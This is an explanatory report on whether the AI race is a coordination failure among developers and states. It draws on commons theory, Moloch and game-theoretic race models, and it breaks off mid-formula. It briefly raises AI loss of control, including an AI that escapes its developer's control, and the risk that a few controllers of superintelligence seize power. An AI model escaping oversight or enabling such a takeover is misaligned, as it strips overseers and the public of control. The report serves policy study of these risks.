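# Is the AI race a failure of human institutions to coordinate?

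## What does it mean to call AI development a coordination failure?

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to be first to build much more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable AI models of their day. Among states, the United States and China matter most.

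The heads of these companies warn that the technology could be catastrophic, yet they keep making it more powerful. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh's September 2026 article in Fortune, presents these two facts together. By the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), but they were still building the technology.

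Many people who work on AI say that each company would prefer slower and safer development, but that a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to a less careful rival and make the world no safer. They say governments face the same problem with one another. This report uses "coordination diagnosis" for the claim that a coordination failure among developers and states is the main cause of dangerous AI development. A coordination failure, in the broad sense, is any case in which parties miss an outcome they all prefer because they cannot trust one another or hold one another to an agreement. If the diagnosis is right, better engineering will not be enough to make AI development safe. According to *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, companies and nations that each act rationally can still produce an outcome none of them wants, even if every individual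 AI system is reliable.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) illustrates coordination failure in *Meditations on Moloch* with a thousand companies that each own a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1. If all thousand pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

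| Farms with the filter off | Monthly profit, filter off | Monthly profit, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

Suppose one owner switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, for a net gain of $299, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. That combined $999 loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. Every other owner can make the same $299 gain, however many filters are already off, so the owners switch theirs off one after another. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with. Once all the filters are off, no owner gains by restarting his alone, because he would pay $300 to recover $1.

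That last state is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. The situation at the lake is a collective action problem, because each party acts sensibly for itself but helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together.

The farm owners in Alexander's example try a voluntary pact. One of them, Mike, refuses to join and earns $999 to everyone else's $699, and the pact collapses. A fine of $300 a month on any farm with its filter off would work better, because it would turn the $299 gain from switching off a filter into a $1 loss, but somebody would have to be able to inspect the filters and collect the money.

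Not every coordination failure has these payoffs. The lake is a large prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish choice is best for each party whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, restraint is best for each party as long as the others are restrained too. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, reserves the term "coordination problem" for cases where individual and common interests mostly align, such as agreeing on a shared technical platform. It treats a competitive AI race as a harder kind of case. People arguing publicly about AI tend to use "coordination failure" for both.

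### Why some groups manage it

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson asked why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. His explanation concerns goods that nobody can be kept from using. Clean water reaches the owner who paid for a filter and the owner who did not, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Olson expected large groups to fail unless someone coerces the members or rewards them privately for contributing. He expected small groups to do better because each member has a larger stake in the result. On the lake, one farm's waste does $1,000 of damage a month. If there were three farms instead of a thousand, each owner's own waste would cost that owner about $333 a month, which is more than the price of a filter, so every owner would run one without any pact.

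There are few frontier developers, so by Olson's reasoning they should find restraint easier than a thousand fish farmers would. But the fish farmers who pollute the lake also suffer from the pollution, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt do not own an AI company. The developers might therefore all be content with the race while the public carries the risk. This would be an enormous externality and would look much like a coordination failure, but it would not be one, because no developer would want an agreement to restrain the race.

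The best-known illustration of the problem comes from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 *Science* article by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Herders share an open pasture. Each keeps all the profit from adding an animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so each adds animals until the grass is gone. Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would work, and he recommended private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

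In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries that their users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. At Alanya in Turkey, unrestrained fishing had led to hostility and at times violence among about a hundred fishers by the early 1970s. After roughly a decade of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots for the fishing spots every September. Each boat then moves along one spot a day, so everyone gets a turn at the good ones. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher who finds another boat on his spot will object. Ostrom also recorded fisheries elsewhere in Turkey where no such system developed. Her successful cases tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, users who monitored one another, penalties that started small, and a government that let the users make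 rules.

So payoffs like the lake's do not doom a group, and a payoff table alone cannot prove that the AI race is inevitable. But Alanya is not a very comforting precedent. Its fishers could see each other's boats and had ten years to experiment. AI developers do much of their work out of each other's sight, and their products change a great deal in one year. de Neufville lists government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation as the main types of remedy, and judges that none fits the whole range of AI problems.

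### "Meditations on Moloch"

The fish farms are one of fourteen examples in Alexander's essay, which people who worry about AI still cite as the classic statement of the problem. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, is responsible for the prisons, smokestacks and madhouses of modern life. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone inside it hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Each citizen obeys as long as they expect the others to, so the shocks continue even though nobody wants them.

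He calls such situations multipolar traps. Many independent parties act with no authority over them, and the best course for each leaves all of them worse off. In his account, people compete for one thing, such as profit, votes or military strength, and a chance comes up to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse fall behind or disappear, until every survivor has taken it. Their relative positions are then the same as before, but they have lost the other thing they valued. The process repeats with each new chance and, if carried to the end, strips away everything that a competitor can trade for an advantage.

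Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's collection of extracts, describes a public school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August to give pupils more time before standardised tests. The blogger expects the other schools to follow, leaving the rankings unchanged and the August holiday gone. Economists had already described something similar. A commenter on Armstrong's *Moloch* (2014), a response to the essay, pointed to Robert Frank's "positional arms race", in which every country buys more bombs and the balance of power stays the same. AI developers might likewise cut back on safety testing to compete, and end up in the same relative positions.

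Most of life is plainly not as bad as the argument predicts, and Alexander offers four explanations, which he sorts into "three bad reasons" and one good one:

- Excess resources. People with plenty to spare can afford art, love and other things that win no competition.
- Physical limits. A slaveholder who works people to death loses their labour, so even the cruellest competitor has to stop somewhere.
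- Utility maximisation. Companies win partly by giving customers what they want, and politicians by giving voters what they want.
- Coordination. Governments, guilds, religions and friendships change the incentives of the people inside them.

The bad reasons may not last. Alexander expects new technology to use up the surplus and overcome the physical limits, and automation could let an economy run with less and less regard for what workers or customers value. That leaves coordination, but the people in governments and guilds compete for jobs and status, so these institutions can fall into traps of their own. He ends by hoping for what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligent AI that holds human values and is strong enough to stop the competition. This ending fits poorly with how people now use the essay, because a developer who believed it would have a reason to build such an AI before anyone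 worse did.

His critics mostly think he overstates how strong the competition is. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on an economics blog, imagines a citizen of the electric-shock country telling his family over dinner that the rules are nonsense. They agree, they don't kill him because he is family, and the idea spreads from friend to friend. Real people meet repeatedly, talk and care somewhat about each other, and the standard models leave much of this out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* argues that people who despair are picturing something close to perfect competition, where nobody has any slack. The next essay in his series, *Perfect Competition*, concludes that since a great deal of value survives, competition must be imperfect.

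These replies seriously weaken the claim that competition will destroy everything. They weaken the coordination diagnosis much less, because it requires only that competition erode one value, caution, for long enough to build something dangerous. A different remark in Nintil is a bigger problem for the diagnosis. The writer suggests that sweatshop owners may run unsafe buildings because they do not care much about their workers. If so, the unsafe buildings reflect what the owners want and are not a coordination failure.

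### Four claims in one

The coordination diagnosis bundles together four claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. The parties prefer a slower path for everyone to the race they are in.
2. Slowing down alone is costly to each of them.
3. Nothing now binds them to slow down together.
4. Institutions could have bound them.

The evidence that the parties would prefer to slow down is mostly what people have said. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Companies can say this without slowing down, and they are not the only parties to the race. President Trump has stressed the importance of winning the race against China, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). If the companies want to slow down but a government does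 not, the race would be only partly a coordination failure.

Slowing down alone is probably costly, given the money involved. Quartz reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the trillions of dollars at stake as the "trap". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. But Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to the full text of VandeHei and Allen's column in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and a company with a comfortable lead might manage a longer delay. AI development is a coordination failure only if useful restraint, which may take many months, would cost more than any company will pay on its own.

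The easiest claim to check is that no binding rules hold all the serious competitors to a slower pace together, though plenty of ordinary law applies to AI companies. The companies signed an accord at the White House in late September, but it was voluntary, and by early December the United States had passed no new law on the matter, as Ya Libnan also reports.

The word "failure" fits only if institutions could have restrained the competitors. An earthquake is not a coordination failure, because no institution could have prevented it. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disputes the pessimistic case that regulation would probably not work and that no pause could last while the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The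 Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Slow institutions might still have acted in time if they had started earlier. The claim that institutions could have restrained the competitors is the hardest of the four to test, because it concerns events that did not happen.

Three rival diagnoses contradict different parts of this one. The first is that the competitors do not want to slow down. The race would then be what game theorists call a deadlock, where the parties would rather all race than all hold back. Technological determinists, who believe that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it, deny that any institution could have changed the outcome much. Those who blame the economic and political order can accept nearly all of the four claims and still deny that the missing agreement is the main cause, because they think that order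 makes restraint so difficult and keeps governments from imposing it.

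## How can competition push developers into risks that none of them wants?

A fish farmer who switches off a filter does a known amount of damage every month, but a developer who skips a safety test will usually cause no harm and may occasionally cause a catastrophe. A model of the AI race therefore has to include probabilities. Researchers have built such models since at least 2013 by assuming what developers want and working out what they would then do. These models can show how people who dread a disaster might still cause one, but they can't show whether the people who run AI companies resemble the modeled developers.

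### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

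Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses would have high enmity, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

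Now suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes if

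s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can choose safety of up to D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows safety of 0.5. The follower could then overtake with safety just under 0.3, but it also gets 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the teams are exactly level, D is 0 and safety falls to 0 for any enmity above 0. Each can always win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left.

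At enmity 0.4, the result is a true coordination failure. In the race, the leader gets 0.5 and the follower 0.3. If both accepted complete safety, the leader would still win, and they would get 1 and 0.6. But the follower could then break the agreement, win with safety just under 0.8, and get nearly 0.8 instead of 0.6, so someone has to enforce the agreement. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's victory, safe or unsafe, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement. A company or country that knows it is behind can benefit from a safety agreement only if it places some value on a rival's safe victory.

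Armstrong and colleagues then average over the teams' possible capabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. The paper considers three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

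| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger throughout the table, but it can lower the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

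Surprisingly, complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases in the model. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has to choose one level of safety for every position it might be in, including a comfortable lead. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two strong teams that learn they are nearly tied drop their precautions to avoid falling behind.

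This complicates efforts to restrain the race through verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. In the model, though, the harm comes from knowing who is ahead. An inspector who confirmed that a rival was taking precautions without revealing its progress would not supply that knowledge, though this may be hard to arrange in practice. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. In a later model, presented in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), verification slows the race during development but makes it unstable near the end, when one party might break out.

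They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and common aims, and steering research towards methods where carelessness brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to companies that promise in advance to give away much of an enormous profit, which makes winning less valuable. It also averages a company's payoff over all the positions it might end up in, and by that measure even bitter rivals want a deal if they make it before anyone knows who is ahead. With two companies, enmity 1 and µ = 2, each company's average payoff is 0.5 under complete safety and about 0.29 in a race where all capabilities are known.

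"Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges several simplifications in its model. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, capabilities are either known exactly or not at all, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reaching it gradually. A bigger weakness is that the modelled race ends when one team wins. Frontier developers have released one AI model after another for years, several sell comparable products at the same time, and a company that comes second usually gets another try.

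### Racing at a loss

Economists modeled such races long before anyone applied the models to AI. In patent-race models such as Glenn Loury's "Market Structure and Innovation" (1979), companies spend money on research and only the first to succeed gets the patent. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and entering the race costs 10. A lone company expects to make 90. Two companies with equal chances each expect to make 40. Others gain by joining until there are ten companies, which together spend 100 to win a prize of 100. The tenth company speeds up the invention only slightly, and most of its expected winnings would otherwise have gone to the other nine.

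A patent race can draw too much investment, though it can also draw too little because inventors seldom capture the full value of their inventions. Overinvestment in a patent race mostly wastes money, but in AI it could make a catastrophe more likely.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share of the pool goes into speed. One explanation is that a company with no rivals loses only time by being careful, while a company with nine rivals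 may lose the race. Its safety work will also probably be wasted if only the winner's safety work matters and it has a one in ten chance of winning.

Once more than a certain number of companies are competing, building AGI has negative expected value for them, but they race to build it anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it if there is no catastrophe, that every company loses 500 if there is one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The builder's expected value is then 80 − 100 = −20, so every company would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if four rivals are going to build it regardless, a company that stays out still has an expected loss of 100. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, its expected loss is only 84. It would join even if doing so raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 23%, which would put everyone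 else on Earth at greater risk.

In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that because a catastrophe would also hit companies that stayed out of the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar situation, a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off.

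This may explain why executives who call AI potentially catastrophic spend billions on building it. They may believe their warnings and still be right that continuing is best for their own company. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to keep up. The explanation works only if companies expect the race to leave them worse off. If there are few enough companies, AGI has a positive expected value in the model, and a company that is happy to race could say the same things.

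The same paper finds that a company can sometimes help itself by slowing down, if it can convince its rivals that it will stick to that. The rivals then have less to fear from coming second and can put more effort into safety. The two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues shows a similar effect. If the leader, with its lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, binds itself to complete safety, the follower overtakes it. But the follower can now win with safety just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster drops from 50% to about 20%, and the leader's own payoff barely falls, from 0.5 to 0.48. Slowing down alone can therefore reduce the risk, contrary to the usual claim that it achieves nothing. This depends heavily on the leader being unable to quietly drop its commitment, and on there being no third team close enough behind the second to drive safety back down.

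The results on policy are mixed:

- Limits on resources such as computing power always delay AGI, but they can make it less safe when it comes. With few companies in the race, extra resources can go partly into safety, so taking them away can do harm. With more companies than the critical number, extra resources make catastrophe more likely and limits help.
- Fewer companies means a smaller share for speed. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.
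- A public project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to be more careful. A government that wanted its project to win would presumably just be adding another racer.

### Are two rivals worse than ten?

The result that more companies mean more danger depends on the model's design. Polborn's earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes developers less reckless.

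In this model, every developer brings a product to market and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a product stronger but may cross an unknown threshold and cause a catastrophe, so the risk depends entirely on the least careful developer. Any developer more careful than that weakens its own product without lowering the risk, so in equilibrium all developers are equally careless. The level of caution they can sustain depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

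Polborn measures a developer's wish to win as the value of victory divided by the loss from a catastrophe. His example is the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project when some of its scientists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Compton first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that, which would make his ratio zero. According to a later account, he was willing to go ahead if the odds of ignition were below about three in a million.

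Suppose that every developer puts the value at a tenth. How much risk they end up taking depends on how decisive an advantage is:

| Chance that a product 10% stronger beats a single rival | Risk with 2 developers | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 42% | 32% | 21% |

These figures, calculated from Polborn's formula, are for the least dangerous equilibrium. Two developers who fear catastrophe ten times as much as they value victory can end up accepting a 42% chance of catastrophe, even though they would have the same odds of winning if both stayed at a safe level. The risk falls as more developers join because relaxing safety slightly is less likely to put a developer ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one. The harm a catastrophe does to the developer who causes it hardly changes, since that developer doesn't survive, however many rivals it has.

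On the fish farmers' lake, a larger group does worse because each owner bears a smaller share of the damage. Extinction is different, since every developer would bear the whole loss however many there were. In the 2026 paper, a larger field is still more dangerous, because new companies divide a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed. Both papers find that one developer would be safer than two, though people might fear a monopoly on such a technology for other reasons. They disagree about whether going from five developers to three would help. A regulator considering a merger between two AI companies would need to know which paper is closer to the truth, and neither offers data that would settle it.

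### How unsafe practice spreads

The developers in these models calculate their best move. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead use evolutionary game theory, which assumes that developers have habits and tend to copy whoever is doing better. A hundred players race in pairs over many rounds. They earn a little in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. Safe players pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe players pay nothing and move at a higher speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings. A third kind of player starts safe and then copies its opponent's previous move.

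In one of the paper's settings, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast. The small earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe players share the prize and average 50 each per round. Two unsafe players finish in about 67 rounds and would average 75 each per round, minus any losses from setbacks. An unsafe player who races against a safe one wins the whole prize.

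| Chance of a setback from unsafe work | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Players who imitate each other tend to adopt the habit that earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. When the chance of a setback is 60%, a safe player averages 25 against that mix and an unsafe player averages 45. Unsafe work spreads until everyone does it and earns 30, although they would all have earned 50 by staying safe. At 90%, unsafe work averages only about 11, so safe work spreads without any help. At 20%, unsafe work spreads but leaves the players better off than if they had all stayed safe, so by their own standards coordination has not failed.

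The same comparisons give two thresholds for the chance of a setback. The players are better off if all are safe when the chance is above 1 − 1/s, and safe habits spread when it is above 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%, and the range between them is the paper's "dilemma zone". If skipping precautions doubled a developer's speed (s = 2), the zone would run from 50% to 83%.

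Regulation that restrains unsafe work helps in the dilemma zone. Above it, the rules change nothing because developers are already careful, and below it, they reduce the players' earnings. A regulator therefore has to know roughly how risky the work is and how much time developers save by being careless, and nobody knows either figure for advanced AI. In a race so long that earnings along the way outweigh the prize, safe players and copiers do better than unsafe ones over much of the range, and in some conditions the authors would encourage more risk-taking.

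The copiers make no difference to safety in a short race, although copying an opponent's last move is a well-known way to sustain cooperation in repeated games. By the time a copier responds, its unsafe opponent is already ahead and moving fast. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested people in a race of this kind, adds another type of copier, who starts out unsafe.

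Since copying alone does not make development safe, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe players in its model punish or reward other players. A safe player can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this also slows the safe player. If the penalty is severe enough to stop the rival altogether, safe behavior prevails throughout the dilemma zone. Punishment holds back useful innovation when it is too heavy or when the unsafe work would have done more good than harm. Rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff with careful developers, avoid this problem and in several scenarios speed up development while keeping it safe.

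The weakest point of these models is how they treat harm. In the main version, a setback ruins only the racer who took the risk. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the damage spreads to other racers, but "social welfare" still means the racers' average earnings. If a failure could also harm the public, unsafe work would be good for society in fewer cases, and regulation would be useful at risk levels where the racers themselves would prefer none. A population of a hundred equal racers is also an odd way to represent a handful of companies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) partly fixes this by placing the race on networks in which some developers have far more influence than others.

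### Liability, reputation and safety that sells

Most of these models treat safety as only a cost until a disaster happens. But real companies can be sued or lose customers over unsafe products, and they can sell more of a product because people trust it. Any of these could make caution profitable.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. If a system turns out to be unsafe, its company is liable for part of the harm. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, because its users supply data that improve the product and then find it inconvenient to switch. When testing is very accurate, the companies would earn more in total if both waited, but the advantage of going first can make both release early.

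Competition can also make companies too cautious. AI systems resemble one another, so when one company releases its system, the other learns whether its own is likely to be safe. Each may therefore wait for the other to release first. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is relatively low, the companies release too early. When it is higher, they hold back more than is good for them jointly, and when it is higher still, neither would release immediately even if they were acting together. The case for waiting depends partly on the assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and so prevent further harm. That assumption suits a chatbot that gives bad advice better than an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

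Choi and colleagues find that a company with no competitors has the same interests as society when it pays for the same share of the harm from its product as it receives of the total benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would keep useful products off the market, since it receives only part of the benefit. With two companies, the right liability rule gives them good reasons to wait together, but each still gains by releasing first. Choi and colleagues would therefore also reduce the advantage of releasing first where possible, and regulate risky releases directly where it isn't.

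Liability is limited as a deterrent to extinction because no one would be left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* responds that the same kind of failure could also cause smaller disasters, whose survivors could sue. Since a company can't tell in advance which it will get, the threat of a lawsuit should discourage a release that might cause either. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and the damage from a disaster well short of extinction could be many times that amount.

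Reputation has a similar limit. A developer that expects to sell to the same customers for years has a reason to avoid visible accidents, but a model of a single race leaves out this incentive. Han and colleagues come closest to including it. In their model, others may discover an unsafe player, who then earns nothing for that round. But concern for reputation protects the public only from failures that people can see and trace to the company, and reputation matters less to a company that believes the next model will decide who wins.

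Safety may also be part of what makes an AI useful. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a forum post that announced the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, suggested that teams would need to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work in the real world. A bank won't buy an AI that leaks its customers' data, so a developer doesn't fall behind by fixing that. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for an AI that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. When the danger is to people who aren't customers, developers still face roughly the same trade-off between speed and safety as in the models of the race.

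## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 and a rabbit is worth 1. If both wait for the stag, neither gains by leaving. If one leaves, the other gets nothing by waiting, so he should go after a rabbit too. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they catch the stag. A hunter will stay without any threat of punishment if he is more than 25% sure that the other will stay, since a 25% chance of 4 is worth as much as a certain 1.

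Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma like the fish farmers', because an owner gains by switching off his filter even if he is certain the others will keep theirs on.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down needs an enforcer who can deter cheating, and no authority over both the United States and China exists to do that. If it is a stag hunt, each side needs good enough evidence that the other is holding back. That evidence may also be hard to get, but it doesn't require a world government.

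### The case that no agreement can last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to bring about a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. He argues that any government that understood AI well enough to want a treaty would also understand what it could win by breaking one, so each side would be tempted to "break out" and would fear that the other was about to. He also points out that climate treaties, which he considers a far easier problem, have not gone well.

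He would rather have the United States and its allies build a healthy lead and use part of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, since a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. But only one side can be ahead, and the other has a strong incentive to catch up.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear weapons are a bad precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and they deter its rival because the country could fire back. Ash says that people who fear AI see building a superintelligence and "firing" it as the same action. A country that has kept its promise not to build one therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds one and manages to control it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of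 catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

### How danger changes the payoffs

The post that quotes Ash is by a philosophy teacher, who replies with a small model. Two sides each choose whether to race or hold back. A side that gets to superintelligence first and keeps control of it gains W, and the other side loses W. With probability p, the winner loses control, which does harm d to both sides. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the danger remains. If neither races, nothing happens. One side's expected payoffs are then:

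| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(1 − p)W − pd |
| Race | (1 − p)W − pd | −pd |

Against a rival who races, racing is always better (unless p is 1). The danger is there anyway, and racing gives a side an even chance of being the one that wins. Against a rival who holds back, racing pays only if

(1 − p)W > pd, which simplifies to p < W/(W + d).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and d = 9), the threshold is 10%. The table gives the payoffs on either side of it.

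| Outcome for one side | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a side that could trust its rival completely would still race, because it would expect 0.50 from racing and 0 from holding back. At 20%, racing would bring an expected loss of 1 instead of a safe 0, even though that side would be certain to finish first.

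Ash's threshold of 50% is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. How bad it would be to lose is central to Ash's argument, but it doesn't affect the threshold, because a side deciding whether to break an agreement its rival is keeping is comparing winning with the status quo, and it doesn't lose to its rival in either case.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had made much the same point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) with a series of games. In her ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 point by arming and takes 10 from the other if it arms alone. Arming alone therefore gains 9 points, and each side arms whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", anything that either side builds destroys everyone. A side that builds alone loses 11 points, and the existence of a rival is no reason to build. She compares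 this to people not eating sand, which takes no treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. A third game falls between these two, with a 50% chance of destruction. A side loses 1 point if it builds alone, 6 if both build, and 10 if only the other builds, so each side wants to do whatever the other does.

Even if companies and governments are racing to build AI, they may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a game in which players benefit from speed. Several cities may be rushing to haul wooden horses through their gates, and each may be making a mistake. Both sides also race in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, so we can't tell which game they are in just by observing that they are racing.

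A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure d/W, and its value depends on whose payoffs go into the table. A commenter on the post pointed out that if superintelligence is built quickly, one powerful person might live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks that way might put W at or above d, which gives a threshold of 50% or more. On the other hand, the danger may include more than loss of control, which would make racing less attractive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from Aschenbrenner's own assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. It argues that a nuclear-armed rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished, and that the few people who controlled the finished system could overthrow their own government.

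Restraint can also mean building the same thing more carefully. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the second gets B. A careful country has a chance x of beating a hurried one, with x below one half, and if either hurries, both pay a shared cost c. Hurrying beats care against a careful rival if

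(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

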